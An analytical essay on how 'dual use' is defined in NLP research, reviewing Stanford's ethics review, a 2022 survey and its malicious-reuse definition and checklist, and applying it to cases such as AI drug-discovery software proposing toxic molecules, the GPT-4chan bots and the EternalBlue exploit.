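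They wanted to fill the gap left by ethics boards, which look mainly at risks to a study's participants. Under US federal regulations, these boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

The review has four steps:

1. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. It describes risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains how the design of the project will reduce them.
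2. The funding programme judges the scientific merit of the proposals and forwards those it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a panel read each proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel includes computer scientists, philosophers, historians, doctors and social scientists.
4. The panel either recommends the project or asks the researchers to respond first. The programme releases no money until the process is complete, though it keeps the final decision.

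Under the instructions, applicants imagine that someone else builds on their work, or that a company outside their control replicates it. In early trials, applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers required them to say what they would do about it.

In its first year, the review handled six large grants and 35 small ones. The panel requested responses from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project.

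Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues from the 35 small projects into 14 categories. They defined dual use as concerns about "the technology being co-opted for nefarious purposes or by motivated actors", and gave mass surveillance by an authoritarian government as the example. This definition is close to malicious reuse, because co-opting a technology means turning it to a purpose it was not made for. Other categories cover the harms that Hovy and Spruit had grouped with dual use. The table compares dual use with four of these categories.

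| Issue | Researchers' statements | Panel's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Unequal representation in data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Harm to society, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Malfunction or user error | 2 | 4 |

Researchers raised dual use in 29 per cent of the proposals, and the panel raised it in 23 per cent. The panel's figures count only issues that the researchers had not already identified, so the two sets of proposals probably overlap little. If they do not overlap at all, dual use came up in 18 of the 35 projects, and in eight of those only the panel raised it. These were all AI projects at one university, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

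Two projects show what happened when the issue arose. One team wanted to analyse satellite-style remote sensing data for environmental purposes and saw that an authoritarian state could use its models for surveillance. The team argued that the project would add little risk because such states already had the resources to collect the data needed for such models. It also promised to work only on environmental applications, though this promise would not bind anyone who later obtained the models. The panel replied that naming a malicious use does not prevent it, and questioned the assumption that other datasets would attract such states more. It made some suggestions but let the project proceed without requiring the team to respond.

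The other team planned to measure stress at work without invasive sensors, and worried about repressive governments and oppressive employers. The panel asked for specific safeguards. The researchers explained how they would protect the data and agreed that every paper from the project would describe the privacy features and why they mattered.

It is harder to say whether an employer would be misusing this second technology. A government that tracked dissidents with it would clearly be co-opting it, but a manager who monitors employees' stress is using it for something close to its intended purpose. The harm may depend on whether the manager lightens their workload or dismisses them. The review could raise the concern without settling whether it was about misuse or the main use.

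In a survey of the small projects, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their design. Only 23 of the 35 teams answered, and CASBS, the Stanford centre that administers the review, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent. The survey measured what researchers thought of the process and could not show whether anyone was less likely to misuse the results. One engineer said their team had spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because it did not want the panel to find an obvious one first.

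## The survey and the definition of malicious reuse, 2022 to 2023

The organisers of Stanford's review wrote their own one-line definition of dual use to sort the issues that came up. Kaffee and colleagues instead asked people who work in language technology what the term should mean. Their online survey ran from April to June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In December 2023 they published the results, with a definition and a checklist, in a companion volume to the EMNLP proceedings.

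### The questions

The survey had 23 questions, and the team shared it on Reddit and their own Twitter accounts. Respondents described their jobs, picked their fields from the topics of a major conference, and listed the tasks they worked on. The team then showed them the European Union's civil-military definition and a draft definition adapted to NLP. The draft applied "dual use" to tasks that "can be intentionally used for a harmful (secondary) purpose" outside their "main application area".

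Respondents said whether they found the draft appropriate and how they would change it. For each of their own tasks, they described harmful uses and rated how vulnerable the task was to misuse. They also reported which artefacts worried them, when in a project they thought about misuse, what they did to prevent it, and what help their institutions gave them. The team sorted the written answers into categories.

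In one survey instruction, the team gave as examples of problematic uses cases "when models are intentionally deployed out of context or cause harm". Read literally, "or cause harm" includes harm that nobody intended. The team's categories also include such harm. "Oppression", for example, covers language standardisation, which can happen without anyone meaning harm. The survey therefore collected fears about a wider set of harms than the draft covered, which makes the answers about harm harder to interpret.

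### What the respondents reported

Only 48 of the 256 participants completed the survey, and most of them worked in Europe or North America. Fifty-six per cent accepted the draft definition, though most respondents found it vague. About 77 per cent thought dual use was important to their work, and 46 per cent said they considered it often or always.

For many of the tasks, respondents described deliberate manipulation, such as spreading disinformation or polarising people. They also often described the oppression of marginalised groups and surveillance by governments or companies. Other answers included crime, censorship, plagiarism, military uses and "ethics washing", which means using a technique to make a biased system look fair. Respondents were more worried about models, data and methods than about analyses and interfaces.

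Despite these worries, 31.8 per cent of respondents said they did nothing to prevent misuse, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7 per cent tried to choose tasks that were hard to misuse. One of them looked for "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". Others described the risks in their papers, or limited access to their code and data. Only 37.5 per cent felt that their institution supported them in preventing harm to society.

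### How much 48 answers can show

The table's last column, which is not in the paper, gives 95 per cent confidence intervals. These show how far each figure could be from the truth by chance alone if the respondents were a random sample of the field. The calculation assumes 48 answers to each question, except in the last row, where it assumes 44 because 31.8 per cent matches 14 answers out of 44.

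| Finding | Share of respondents | Range for a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the draft definition | 56% | 42–69% |
| Thought dual use important to their work | 77% | 63–87% |
| Considered it often or always | 46% | 33–60% |
| Took no preventive step | 31.8% | 20–47% |

Even on this generous assumption, the survey can't establish that most NLP researchers would have accepted the draft. The respondents were not a random sample, and Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish a survey about it. If all 208 people who did not finish thought dual use unimportant to their work, the share who thought it important would fall from 77 to 14 per cent. If they all thought it important, it would rise to 96 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing answers could easily change the result.

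Some opponents did finish the survey, including one who wrote "Please don't ruin science." The team also warn that their findings reflect a Western view and that concerns may differ elsewhere. This is a serious limitation for a definition that depends on marginalised groups and on what those in power regard as justified. A researcher in a country that jails bloggers might have objected to parts of the definition that seemed harmless to someone in Copenhagen or Boston.

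The survey is better evidence for the range of possible harms than for how many people worry about them. If one dialect specialist describes how a government could use a classifier to single out a minority, the idea deserves attention even if the other 47 respondents never thought of it. The complaints about vagueness are also useful because they gave the team a reason to rewrite the draft. But respondents never voted on the new wording. The 56 per cent accepted a definition that did not mention the developer's intent, and they had no chance to comment on the distinction between violence and sanction.

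### From the draft to the final wording

In the final version, dual use is the malicious reuse of artefacts made without harmful intent. The most important change is from tasks to artefacts. A task in NLP is a type of problem, such as machine translation or authorship attribution, and no particular person makes or releases it. Historians and secret police can both work on authorship attribution, so it's hard to say whose use is its "main application area". An artefact is easier to judge because it has a maker and usually some documentation of what it is for. The clause about intent also makes sense only for artefacts, since a task has no developer.

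This change makes the definition less useful at the start of a project. Respondents who avoided risky tasks were trying to prevent misuse before any artefact existed. Kaffee and colleagues agree that the choice of task matters, but argue that researchers can often identify harms better once they have made an artefact.

The change from "intentionally used" to "malicious reuse" replaces a possibility ("can be used") with an act ("reuse"). "Malicious" is also a stronger word than "intentional", at least in ordinary speech. The team give personalised phishing as an example of criminal reuse, but someone who sends phishing messages wants money and may not care about the victim's distress. Phishing would therefore not count if malice meant wanting people to suffer. The definition makes more sense if acting maliciously means knowingly harming people, whether the harm is the goal or a means to something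 else.

The draft had "secondary" in brackets, so it was unclear whether a harmful purpose had to be secondary. The final definition removes the ambiguity by excluding artefacts whose primary use is harmful.

The paper's abstract gives a shorter definition, "the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts", which does not mention the developer. The two versions differ if, for example, a gang writes a program to steal passwords and a rival gang adapts it to spy on journalists. The rival's reuse fits the abstract's definition, but the full definition excludes it because the original developers meant harm. Some readers know the definition in its short form. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, quotes the abstract's wording when he contrasts the definition with Hovy and Spruit's broader account.

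### Harmless intent and harmless primary use

The full definition requires both that the developer meant no harm and that the artefact's primary use is harmless. An artefact can meet one condition without meeting the other.

A team might write a program to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, hoping that parole boards will release low-risk prisoners sooner. A board that uses the program as planned may still keep a man in prison because people with similar records went on to commit crimes. Kaffee and colleagues count the prediction of reoffending as a primary harmful use, so this harm is not dual use. The program that predicted prison terms in China is a similar case, since its researchers also hoped to make justice fairer.

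The table shows the four combinations. All the programs in it are invented.

| | Harmless primary use | Harmful primary use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer meant no harm | A stylometry program for historians. If somebody reuses it maliciously, that is dual use. | A program to predict reoffending. The harm comes from its primary use, so it is not dual use. |
| Developer meant harm | A popular translation app whose maker wrote it to spy on its users. It is not dual use, because the maker meant harm. | A program to unmask dissidents. It fails both conditions. |

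The translation app belongs in the left-hand column if "primary use" means what most people do with it, which is translate, and in the right-hand column if it means what the maker designed it for. The program to predict reoffending stays in the same column under either definition, because its designers and users have the same purpose.

A developer's good intentions therefore answer only half of the question. The other half, whether a use is harmful, is harder because people disagree. A parole board might regard the program as a public service, while prisoners whose release it delays would not. The definition measures harm by what members of the affected groups perceive. Applied strictly, it would make many ordinary tools harmful in their primary use, including programs that grade essays or sort job applications, because the people they reject lose something.

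It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies to an artefact or only to a particular use of it. Suppose a landlord uses the program that predicts reoffending to drive former prisoners out of a neighbourhood. The developers meant no harm, but the landlord does, and the program was not made for harassing tenants. If the exclusion applies to the whole artefact, this is not dual use, because the program already had a harmful primary use. It is more sensible to exclude only the harm that comes from the primary use, because a program that causes harm in parole hearings can also be maliciously reused.

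The paper also excludes unintended harm, because its definition requires malice. A translation program might turn a sentence about a doctor of unstated sex into one about a man, although neither the developer nor the user wants this. The exclusion would no longer apply if someone knowingly exploited such a flaw. For example, an employer could screen applicants with a program made to grade language tests because it marks down speakers of a certain dialect. This reuse would be malicious even though the developer did not intend the flaw.

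### Violence, sanction and state surveillance

Kaffee and colleagues limit harm to violence and exclude "sanction", or violence that those in power regard as justified. This makes it difficult to classify government surveillance as harm, although surveillance was one of the harms that respondents feared most. Governments have the means and often the motive to reuse language technology for surveillance, and they usually regard their own surveillance as justified.

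A parliament might pass a law allowing the police to run the historian's stylometry program on anonymous blogs. The police might then identify a blogger who has criticised the president, and a court might jail her. On a literal reading, this use is sanctioned, so the definition excludes it. The definition could also exclude use by a secret police force with no legal basis, if the rulers approved, because the test is what those in power think, not what the law permits. Dual use would then include surveillance by stalkers and rogue officials, but not by the governments with the greatest power to persecute people.

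The definition's emphasis on perception leads to the opposite result, since the blogger experiences the arrest as harm. But perception alone is too broad a test. If the police get a warrant and use the program to identify a blackmailer, he will also experience his arrest as harm, and hardly anyone would call this misuse. The requirement of malice excludes that case, because officers protecting the blackmailer's victims are not acting maliciously. It helps less in the blogger's case if the officers sincerely believe she endangers the country.

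"Sanction" can also be read more narrowly, as only penalties for breaking the rules on a technology, as in the team's example. The distinction then means only that fining a company for misusing a language model is not itself a misuse, and lawful surveillance would still count as harm. This reading fits the rest of the paper best, because the team's checklist includes surveillance by "governmental institutions" with no exception for lawful surveillance. However, their general description of sanction does not contain this limit, so a government could cite that description to exempt itself.

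Surveillance by companies is a little easier to classify. An employer who unmasks an anonymous complainant does not govern the country, so calling the act justified would not make it a sanction. Classification becomes difficult again if the state has authorised employers to do this.

### The checklist

Kaffee and colleagues proposed a checklist of eight questions for conferences to add to their existing forms. They also considered other ways to prevent misuse, including limits on dangerous research, ethics boards and better education. Most of these need institutions to act, and education does not reach practitioners without formal research training, whereas a researcher can use a checklist without waiting for anyone else.

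| Question, in shortened form | How it relates to the definition |
|---|---|
| 1. Did you explain the intended use of your artefacts? | Identifies the primary use |
| 2. Can companies or governments use them for surveillance? | Also covers lawful surveillance and tools made for surveillance |
| 3. Can anyone use them for military purposes? | Also covers military use without malice |
| 4. Can anyone use them to harm or oppress any group, particularly a marginalised one? | Also covers tools whose primary use is harmful |
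| 5. Can anyone use them to manipulate people intentionally? | Requires intent, but also covers tools made for manipulation |
| 6. Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse? | Concerns prevention |
| 7. Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? | Concerns prevention |
| 8. Did your institution's ethics board review the artefacts for dual use and approve them? | Concerns prevention |

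Questions 2 to 5 go further than the definition because they are about what people can do with an artefact. The answer can be yes even if nobody has misused the artefact, and it does not depend on what the developer intended or whether the harmful use is the primary one. The developers of the program to predict reoffending would probably have to answer yes to question 4, although their program is not dual use under the definition. For the same reason, a company that builds surveillance software for a ministry would have to answer yes to question 2.

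Question 3 brings back the civil-military meaning of dual use. An army that uses a translation program to talk to refugees has put it to military use without harming anybody. If the army uses the program to choose targets in a war, the state regards the violence as justified, so a literal reading of "sanction" would exclude this use from the definition. Researchers would still have to declare both uses on the form.

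In other respects the checklist covers less than respondents feared. The team based the questions on the harms in the survey but left out ethics washing and plagiarism as too specific, and cyberbullying because it overlapped with oppression. They also left out crime because it was too broad and other questions could cover it. But the questions on surveillance, armies and oppression would not help a researcher notice that a thief could use a voice-cloning program. The question on manipulation might, although its examples are disinformation and polarisation.

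Filling in the form honestly, the programmer of the historian's stylometry program states that it is for dating old texts. Because governments, armies and secret police could also use it to identify writers, the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are yes. Manipulation is less likely, though a forger might use the program to check an imitation of a writer's style. The answer to question 8 is probably no, because the ethics board never saw the project.

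These answers don't determine whether the programmer should publish. The questions don't cover how likely each use is, how much the program would add to what the police can already do, or how much harm would follow. There is no score that would lead to a review. The programmer could fill in the form correctly and still choose to write a paragraph of warning, restrict access or abandon the release.

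The team modelled the checklist partly on those used in medicine, where short checklists have helped reduce human error. A surgical team can check immediately whether it has the right patient, but a researcher who has to say whether anybody can use a dataset for surveillance is making a forecast, and may not find out for years whether it was right.

The answers to questions 7 and 8 depend on the researcher's employer. Researchers whose university has no suitable training or board must answer no to both, however careful they are, while a careless researcher at a richer university may be able to answer yes. The team wanted these questions to start a discussion about institutional support, and a conference could use the answers for that purpose, but they are of little use for judging whether a particular artefact is dangerous.

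### The dispute over checklists

Kaffee and colleagues justified their checklist by arguing that existing ones, including the Responsible NLP Research Checklist, did not cover dual use. Researchers complete the Responsible NLP checklist when they submit papers to ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system for the main NLP conferences. The argument is at best partly right today, because question A2 is about potential risks, and the current guidance lists "potential malicious or unintended harmful effects and uses" among them, with disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples. Another question covers the intended use of new artefacts.

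But A2 also covers environmental impact, fairness, privacy and security. An author who has written two sentences about electricity can honestly answer yes without having thought about misuse. Separate questions would prevent this. The current form, reprinted in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), has no separate question on dual use.

The two researchers also studied how authors fill in the Responsible NLP Checklist. They could do this because conferences had begun to publish the completed forms with accepted papers, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced. They collected 3,214 forms and extracted the answers with software. They found that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the question about risks. Of those who answered no to it at the main conference, 17.1 per cent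 gave no reason, although the guidelines require one.

The form makes the question easy to avoid, because authors have to justify answering "no" but can tick "not applicable" without explanation. Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "no" answers to A2 among 1,809 papers at the main conference, which suggests that most authors who dismissed the question chose "not applicable". Some may have been right to, since a paper on the grammar of a dead language may carry no risk worth discussing. Many authors did not discuss risks, but these figures don't show how many of them should have.

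Across all the questions, the study classed 44.9 per cent of the reasons for answering no as inadequate because they were empty or very short. The two researchers acknowledge that this test is crude, because a good reason can fit into ten words. They recommend that the form reject empty justifications and that reviewers look more closely at papers that don't discuss risks. They also found that a yes didn't always mean a paper discussed risks, because some authors pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters.

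These forms are in some ways better evidence than the 2022 survey because they come from all the accepted papers the two researchers could collect, not from 48 volunteers. They suggest that the volunteers, 77 per cent of whom thought dual use important to their work, were more concerned than the field as a whole. The comparison is loose, because someone can care about misuse without mentioning it in a paper.

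For some kinds of research, the proposed questions would be useless even if everyone answered them carefully. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* examines 80 papers on attacks on language technology and defences against them, and argues that the answers to the questions about military use, oppression and manipulation will typically be yes. A method for breaking a chatbot's safeguards, for example, can help an attacker. Researchers in this area need to know whom to warn before they publish and how much of the code to release, but the checklist has no questions about either.

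Other researchers think the same objection applies to all technology. In October 2024 van Miltenburg surveyed specialists in text generation on behalf of their association and received 23 replies from a mailing list of 400 to 500 people. One respondent called the question about negative effects "ridiculous" and compared the technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. Van Miltenburg answered that academics have a privileged position and should consider how their work affects society. This is a good reason to think about misuse, but it does not show which artefacts need more thought than ordinary tools.

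The malicious-reuse definition also fails to exclude ordinary tools. A hammer's maker means no harm, its main use is harmless, and somebody who attacks a neighbour with it is reusing it maliciously. Because the definition has no threshold for risk or scale, it is too broad, a fault Resnik warned about when he rejected other definitions. Restricting it to "technical and research artefacts" may exclude the hammer but would not exclude a spreadsheet program.

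Defenders of checklists have the more modest aim of prompting authors to think. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), an analysis of an earlier form, describes checklists as a way to remind authors of information that may matter while letting them decide what applies. Strict general rules could hold back research communities whose methods the organisers don't understand well. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) also presents the dual-use checklist as a prompt to consider risks and possible remedies, and stresses that each technology must be considered in its own context. If this is the checklist's only purpose, it can still be useful when an author answers yes to everything, as long as answering leads to some thought.

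How authors answer the dual-use checklist depends partly on how they expect reviewers to treat their answers. On the earlier form, papers with more yeses were more likely to be accepted, because a yes usually meant that the authors had followed good practice. On the dual-use checklist, a yes to question 1, 6, 7 or 8 looks responsible, but a yes to any other question admits a danger. Authors who fear rejection would have a reason to answer no to those other questions, which matter most. ACL Rolling Review's guidance for reviewers, *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, could reduce that fear, since it states that a dataset's potential dual use does not automatically call for a full ethics review.

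## The definition applied to hard cases, 2017 to 2022

Kaffee and colleagues gave short examples of what their definition excludes, but they did not work through a real case from start to finish. Anyone who wants to do that has to answer five questions:

1. Which artefact did someone reuse?
2. Did its developer make it without harmful intent?
3. Is its primary use harmless?
4. Was the new use a secondary one?
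5. Did the reuser act maliciously?

A case is dual use only if there is such an artefact and the other four answers are yes. Probably none of the three cases below meets the definition, although all of them look like dual use at first sight.

### Drug-discovery software that proposed toxic molecules

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug discovery company in North Carolina, to give a talk on how people could misuse artificial intelligence in its field. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's researchers had never thought about this. Their software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules that might work as medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. For the talk, the researchers had it look for toxic ones instead.

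Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The team made none of the molecules and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything. They published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 but withheld details of the method. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe approved, saying that once they had shown a potential threat, they were obliged to go no further.

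The reused artefact is the software. The company made it to find medicines, which is also its harmless primary use. Looking for poisons is a secondary use. But the team wanted to warn people who work on arms control, so the reuse was not malicious, and nothing in this episode yet counts as dual use.

The team used the term anyway, in the title of the commentary and again in July in the title of a follow-up letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). Kaffee and colleagues cite the commentary as earlier work on "concerns of dual use", which is consistent with their definition because people can be concerned about something that has not happened.

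The exercise leaves open how much concern is appropriate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, points out that it showed how easily people can redirect such software, but did not show that the molecules are toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, told Scientific American that past programmes had often failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that such tools had long been open to misuse, but thought the chance of a real threat was "very, very low". He argued that a prediction of toxicity leaves out most of what a weapons designer has to consider, and that existing weapons are already deadly enough that few people have a reason to look for new ones.

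### A language model trained on hateful posts

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a language model he called GPT-4chan. He had trained it to imitate the "Politically Incorrect" section of 4chan, an anonymous message board where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. According to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022), Kilcher then used the model to run bots that wrote more than 30,000 posts on the same board over a few days, without telling readers that bots had written them. He also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People downloaded it over 1,400 times before the site closed access.

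Kilcher reused two artefacts, neither of which was made to hurt anyone. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, traces both to their sources. One was GPT-J, an openly available language model. The other was a dataset of 134.5 million posts from the board, which Papasavva and colleagues published with *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) in the hope that it would help researchers study and understand 4chan.

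It is harder to say whether Kilcher's use was secondary. The answer depends partly on what GPT-J's documentation said about use at the time. Its developer, the research group EleutherAI, now describes the model as unsuitable for deployment without precautions such as supervision or moderation. But the change log of EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* shows that the group revised the section on use in March 2023, nine months after the bots had posted. Kilcher's use should be judged against the version he could have read.

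The dataset has a clearer purpose, and it helps to consider training the model separately from posting with it. Training a model on the posts to see how it behaves is close to what Papasavva and colleagues had in mind, and even some critics accepted the training. In *Decision to Post*, a Hugging Face discussion, the user KCramer could understand making the model but not letting it write 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, agreed, and worried mainly that anyone could now download the model. Flooding the board with more hateful messages is much further from studying it, though Kilcher had at first planned a paper on whether users could tell the bots from people.

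#### Was Kilcher malicious?

Kilcher knew what the model would write and called it "the most horrible model on the internet". Kurenkov read the messages in the project's public chat channel and found three months of work on technical details, an expectation that AI ethics researchers would object, and no written discussion of possible harm. He concluded that Kilcher had wanted, or at least expected, to provoke people, but had also acted out of curiosity.

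Kilcher described the project as a prank. He said users of the board expected bots and foul language, and had merely wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was posting in every thread. He did not release the code for the bots, asked Hugging Face beforehand how to release the model, and wrote documentation that warned against deploying it without strict limits.

If acting maliciously means knowingly harming people, this evidence fits recklessness better than malice. Kilcher did not believe that the posts would hurt anyone, although he made little effort to find out. On that reading, his reuse of the dataset was not dual use. Someone who thinks he must have known that the posts would reinforce hatred would reach the opposite conclusion.

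The size of the harm is also uncertain. KCramer tried the public demonstration four times, got offensive text three times, and guessed that about 20,000 of the posts were toxic. Four trials are too few to support that estimate, since the true share of toxic posts could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all.

Others condemned the project without settling whether it was malicious. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement that called it irresponsible, and Vee counts 360 signatories by 5 July. They included Antonis Papasavva, the first author of the dataset, and Zeerak Talat, who later helped to write the malicious-reuse definition. A definition that requires malice excludes a reuser who is reckless but not malicious, even when a maker of the original artefact objects to the reuse.

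#### How to classify the new model

Once Kilcher released GPT-4chan, it became an artefact that other people could reuse. A stranger who used it to harass a Jewish journalist would clearly be malicious, but whether this would be dual use depends on the model's primary use.

One answer is that GPT-4chan exists to produce hateful text, which is what Kilcher mainly did with it. The harassment would then come from the model's primary use, which is harmful, so the definition would exclude it. Another answer is that the model is a research tool, because its output could be used to train software that detects hate speech. Kurenkov lists several projects that used generated hate speech this way, though none released a model like Kilcher's. Kilcher also presented the model as a test of TruthfulQA, a set of questions for measuring how truthful language models are, because it scored slightly better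 than GPT-3. Vee thinks this was a legitimate criticism of TruthfulQA. Kurenkov replies that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, so the higher score probably meant little.

Hugging Face treated the model as a research tool. Its co-founder Clément Delangue said the company had at first left the model up because it could help researchers, provided the documentation carried warnings and visitors could not run the model on the site. After the complaints, staff hurriedly built a way to restrict access, as Fortune (2022) reported, and soon disabled access altogether. Their notice cites the model's "research scope" and describes generating harmful content on sites that prohibit bots as misuse. On this view, the stranger's harassment would be dual use. If 4chan prohibits bots, Kilcher's own use of the model was also misuse under the notice, and he was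 the first to misuse it.

A later remake shows how much the classification depends on what a developer declares. For *Yotsuba*, frzr-labs trained a newer model on posts from the same board, but it offers downloads only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose legitimacy it can verify. That restriction makes a harmless primary use more believable, although frzr-labs also links to a website where people can try the model. A developer's efforts to keep other users out are better evidence than a stated research purpose, because if the statement were enough, any developer of a hateful model could have it classed as a dual-use artefact by writing one sentence.

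### An intrusion tool made for offence

EternalBlue is a tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In April 2017 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published it along with other hacking tools. On 12 May attackers used a modified version to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer and demands a ransom. Shen (2017), in *Microsoft on WannaCry Ransomware*, cites reports that it had locked more than 200,000 computers. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* says it affected more than 150 countries and mentions hospitals among the victims.

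According to Fox Business' *Microsoft Complains State Hacking Tools Fuel Cyberattack Risks*, Microsoft attributed the tool to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which declined to comment. Fortune (2017) wrote that the agency had built it "for its own use". Reports at the time blamed criminals for WannaCry, and the US government later blamed North Korea.

The attackers undoubtedly meant harm, but EternalBlue fails the conditions about the developer's intent and the primary use because the agency built it to break into other people's computers. It is also doubtful whether the attackers' use was secondary. They wanted money and the agency presumably wanted information, but both used the tool to enter computers without permission.

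Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison fits the exclusion well, because a thief who fires a stolen missile uses it for its intended purpose. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Blames NSA for WannaCrypt* (2017) also quotes Smith on a "completely unintended but disconcerting link" between the actions of states and those of criminals, though the criminals, unlike the agency, did intend the harm.

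The broad reading of "sanction", as any violence that those in power regard as justified, would reverse this result. The agency's own intrusions would not count as harm, so EternalBlue would have an innocent developer and a harmless primary use, and WannaCry would be a clear case of dual use. The broad reading would let any government declare its own weapons innocent, which is another reason to reject it.

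According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before the leak. Many people had not installed it by May, but knowledge that the agency had kept for attacks still helped to protect computers. Forge would call this reverse dual use.

A later adaptation of the tool is harder to classify. In February 2018 a security researcher made EternalBlue work on every version of Windows since 2000. Suppose he wanted to help companies test their defences, and a criminal then used his version to attack a hospital. His version would have a well-meaning developer and a harmless primary use, so the attack would count as dual use. The same attack with the agency's version would not, even though the hospital would need the same protection in both cases.

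### An event or a property

Under the malicious-reuse definition, dual use is an event that occurs when somebody reuses an artefact to do harm. Most older definitions treat it as a property that an artefact or a project has before any misuse. EU law defines dual-use items as those that *can* serve civil and military purposes, and the US biosecurity board asked whether others *could* misapply research. Recent writers still treat it this way. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) describes such research as beneficial work that also poses "substantial potential risk". The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) takes the 40,000 molecules as a demonstration of AI's "inherent dual-use nature".

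The two approaches give different answers about the drug-discovery software. It had misuse potential before the conference organisers wrote to the company, although nobody there noticed until the exercise revealed it. Dual use as an event would begin only when somebody used the software, or a copy of it, to hurt people. If the company gave identical copies to two customers and one of them set out to make a weapon, only that customer's copy would be involved in dual use, but both copies would have had the same potential from the start.

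Kilcher and his critics argued past each other because he was asking whether his model had caused harm, while Kurenkov was asking whether it could be used to cause harm. Kilcher asked for "an actual, concrete instance of 'harm'" that people could not have caused with GPT-2 or GPT-J. Kurenkov answered that this was like releasing a kit for spreading malware and declaring it safe a few days later because nobody had shown any damage.

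The second part of Kilcher's question deserves a better answer, because a model's misuse potential depends on what people could already do without it. If they could produce hateful text as easily with other models, GPT-4chan added little. Kurenkov argues that it did add something, since it saved a programmer with no knowledge of AI the work of training a model. Neither he nor Kilcher measured how much work it saved.

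An event is easier to record than a potential for misuse. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 259* covers GPT-4chan and names who allegedly built and deployed it. A similar list of everything that could be misused would have no obvious end and could cast suspicion on useful software. Von Csefalvay feared this kind of reaction to the drug-discovery commentary and warned that alarming headlines could lead to rules that hold back research without making anyone safer.

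Reviewers who decide whether to publish something cannot wait to see whether anyone maliciously reuses it. In his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, recalls several rounds of review. The Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the commentary before submission. The team had censored it themselves, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed further details. None of them could have used the malicious-reuse definition to decide what to cut, because nobody had maliciously reused anything. Ekins now recommends weighing benefits and risks before the work begins, and asks whether the commentary should have been published at all.

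Judging a study's potential for misuse is difficult because reviewers often cannot test it. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans, of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, described the review of a study on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. Reviewers could not have the proteins made and tested for danger, so they relied on opinion, and their opinions varied widely. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, since material could be cut from a paper until everyone was satisfied.

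Nick Sofroniew, of the AI company EvolutionaryScale, reported that the experts who reviewed its protein model agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. That instruction may explain the agreement, but it also left out the more speculative risks on which experts are most likely to differ.

Someone also has to ask whether the research could be misused. The drug-discovery team wrote of misuse that "we are not trained to consider it". *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Sam Weiss Evans, 2022) argues that better training is not enough, because institutional culture, economics and politics influence which questions scientists ask. The drug-discovery researchers had spent decades using computers to look for medicines before a conference invitation prompted them to consider misuse.

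### Eight combinations of intent and use

The developer's intent, the primary use and the reuser's intent can each be harmless or harmful, which gives eight combinations. The table covers only artefacts that somebody has reused for a secondary purpose. Including WannaCry therefore means treating extortion as a different purpose from spying.

| Developer's intent | Primary use | Reuser's intent | Example | Dual use? |
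|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | A company has its drug-discovery software look for toxic molecules as a warning | No |
| Harmless | Harmless | Malicious | A secret police force unmasks a dissident with a historian's stylometry program | **Yes** |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | A sociologist studies bias with a program that predicts reoffending | No |
| Harmless | Harmful | Malicious | A landlord uses that program to drive out former prisoners | No |
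| Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | A linguist studies the output of a popular translation app that its maker wrote to spy on users | No |
| Harmful | Harmless | Malicious | A fraudster translates scam messages with that app | No |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Microsoft repairs Windows using the NSA's knowledge of a flaw | No |
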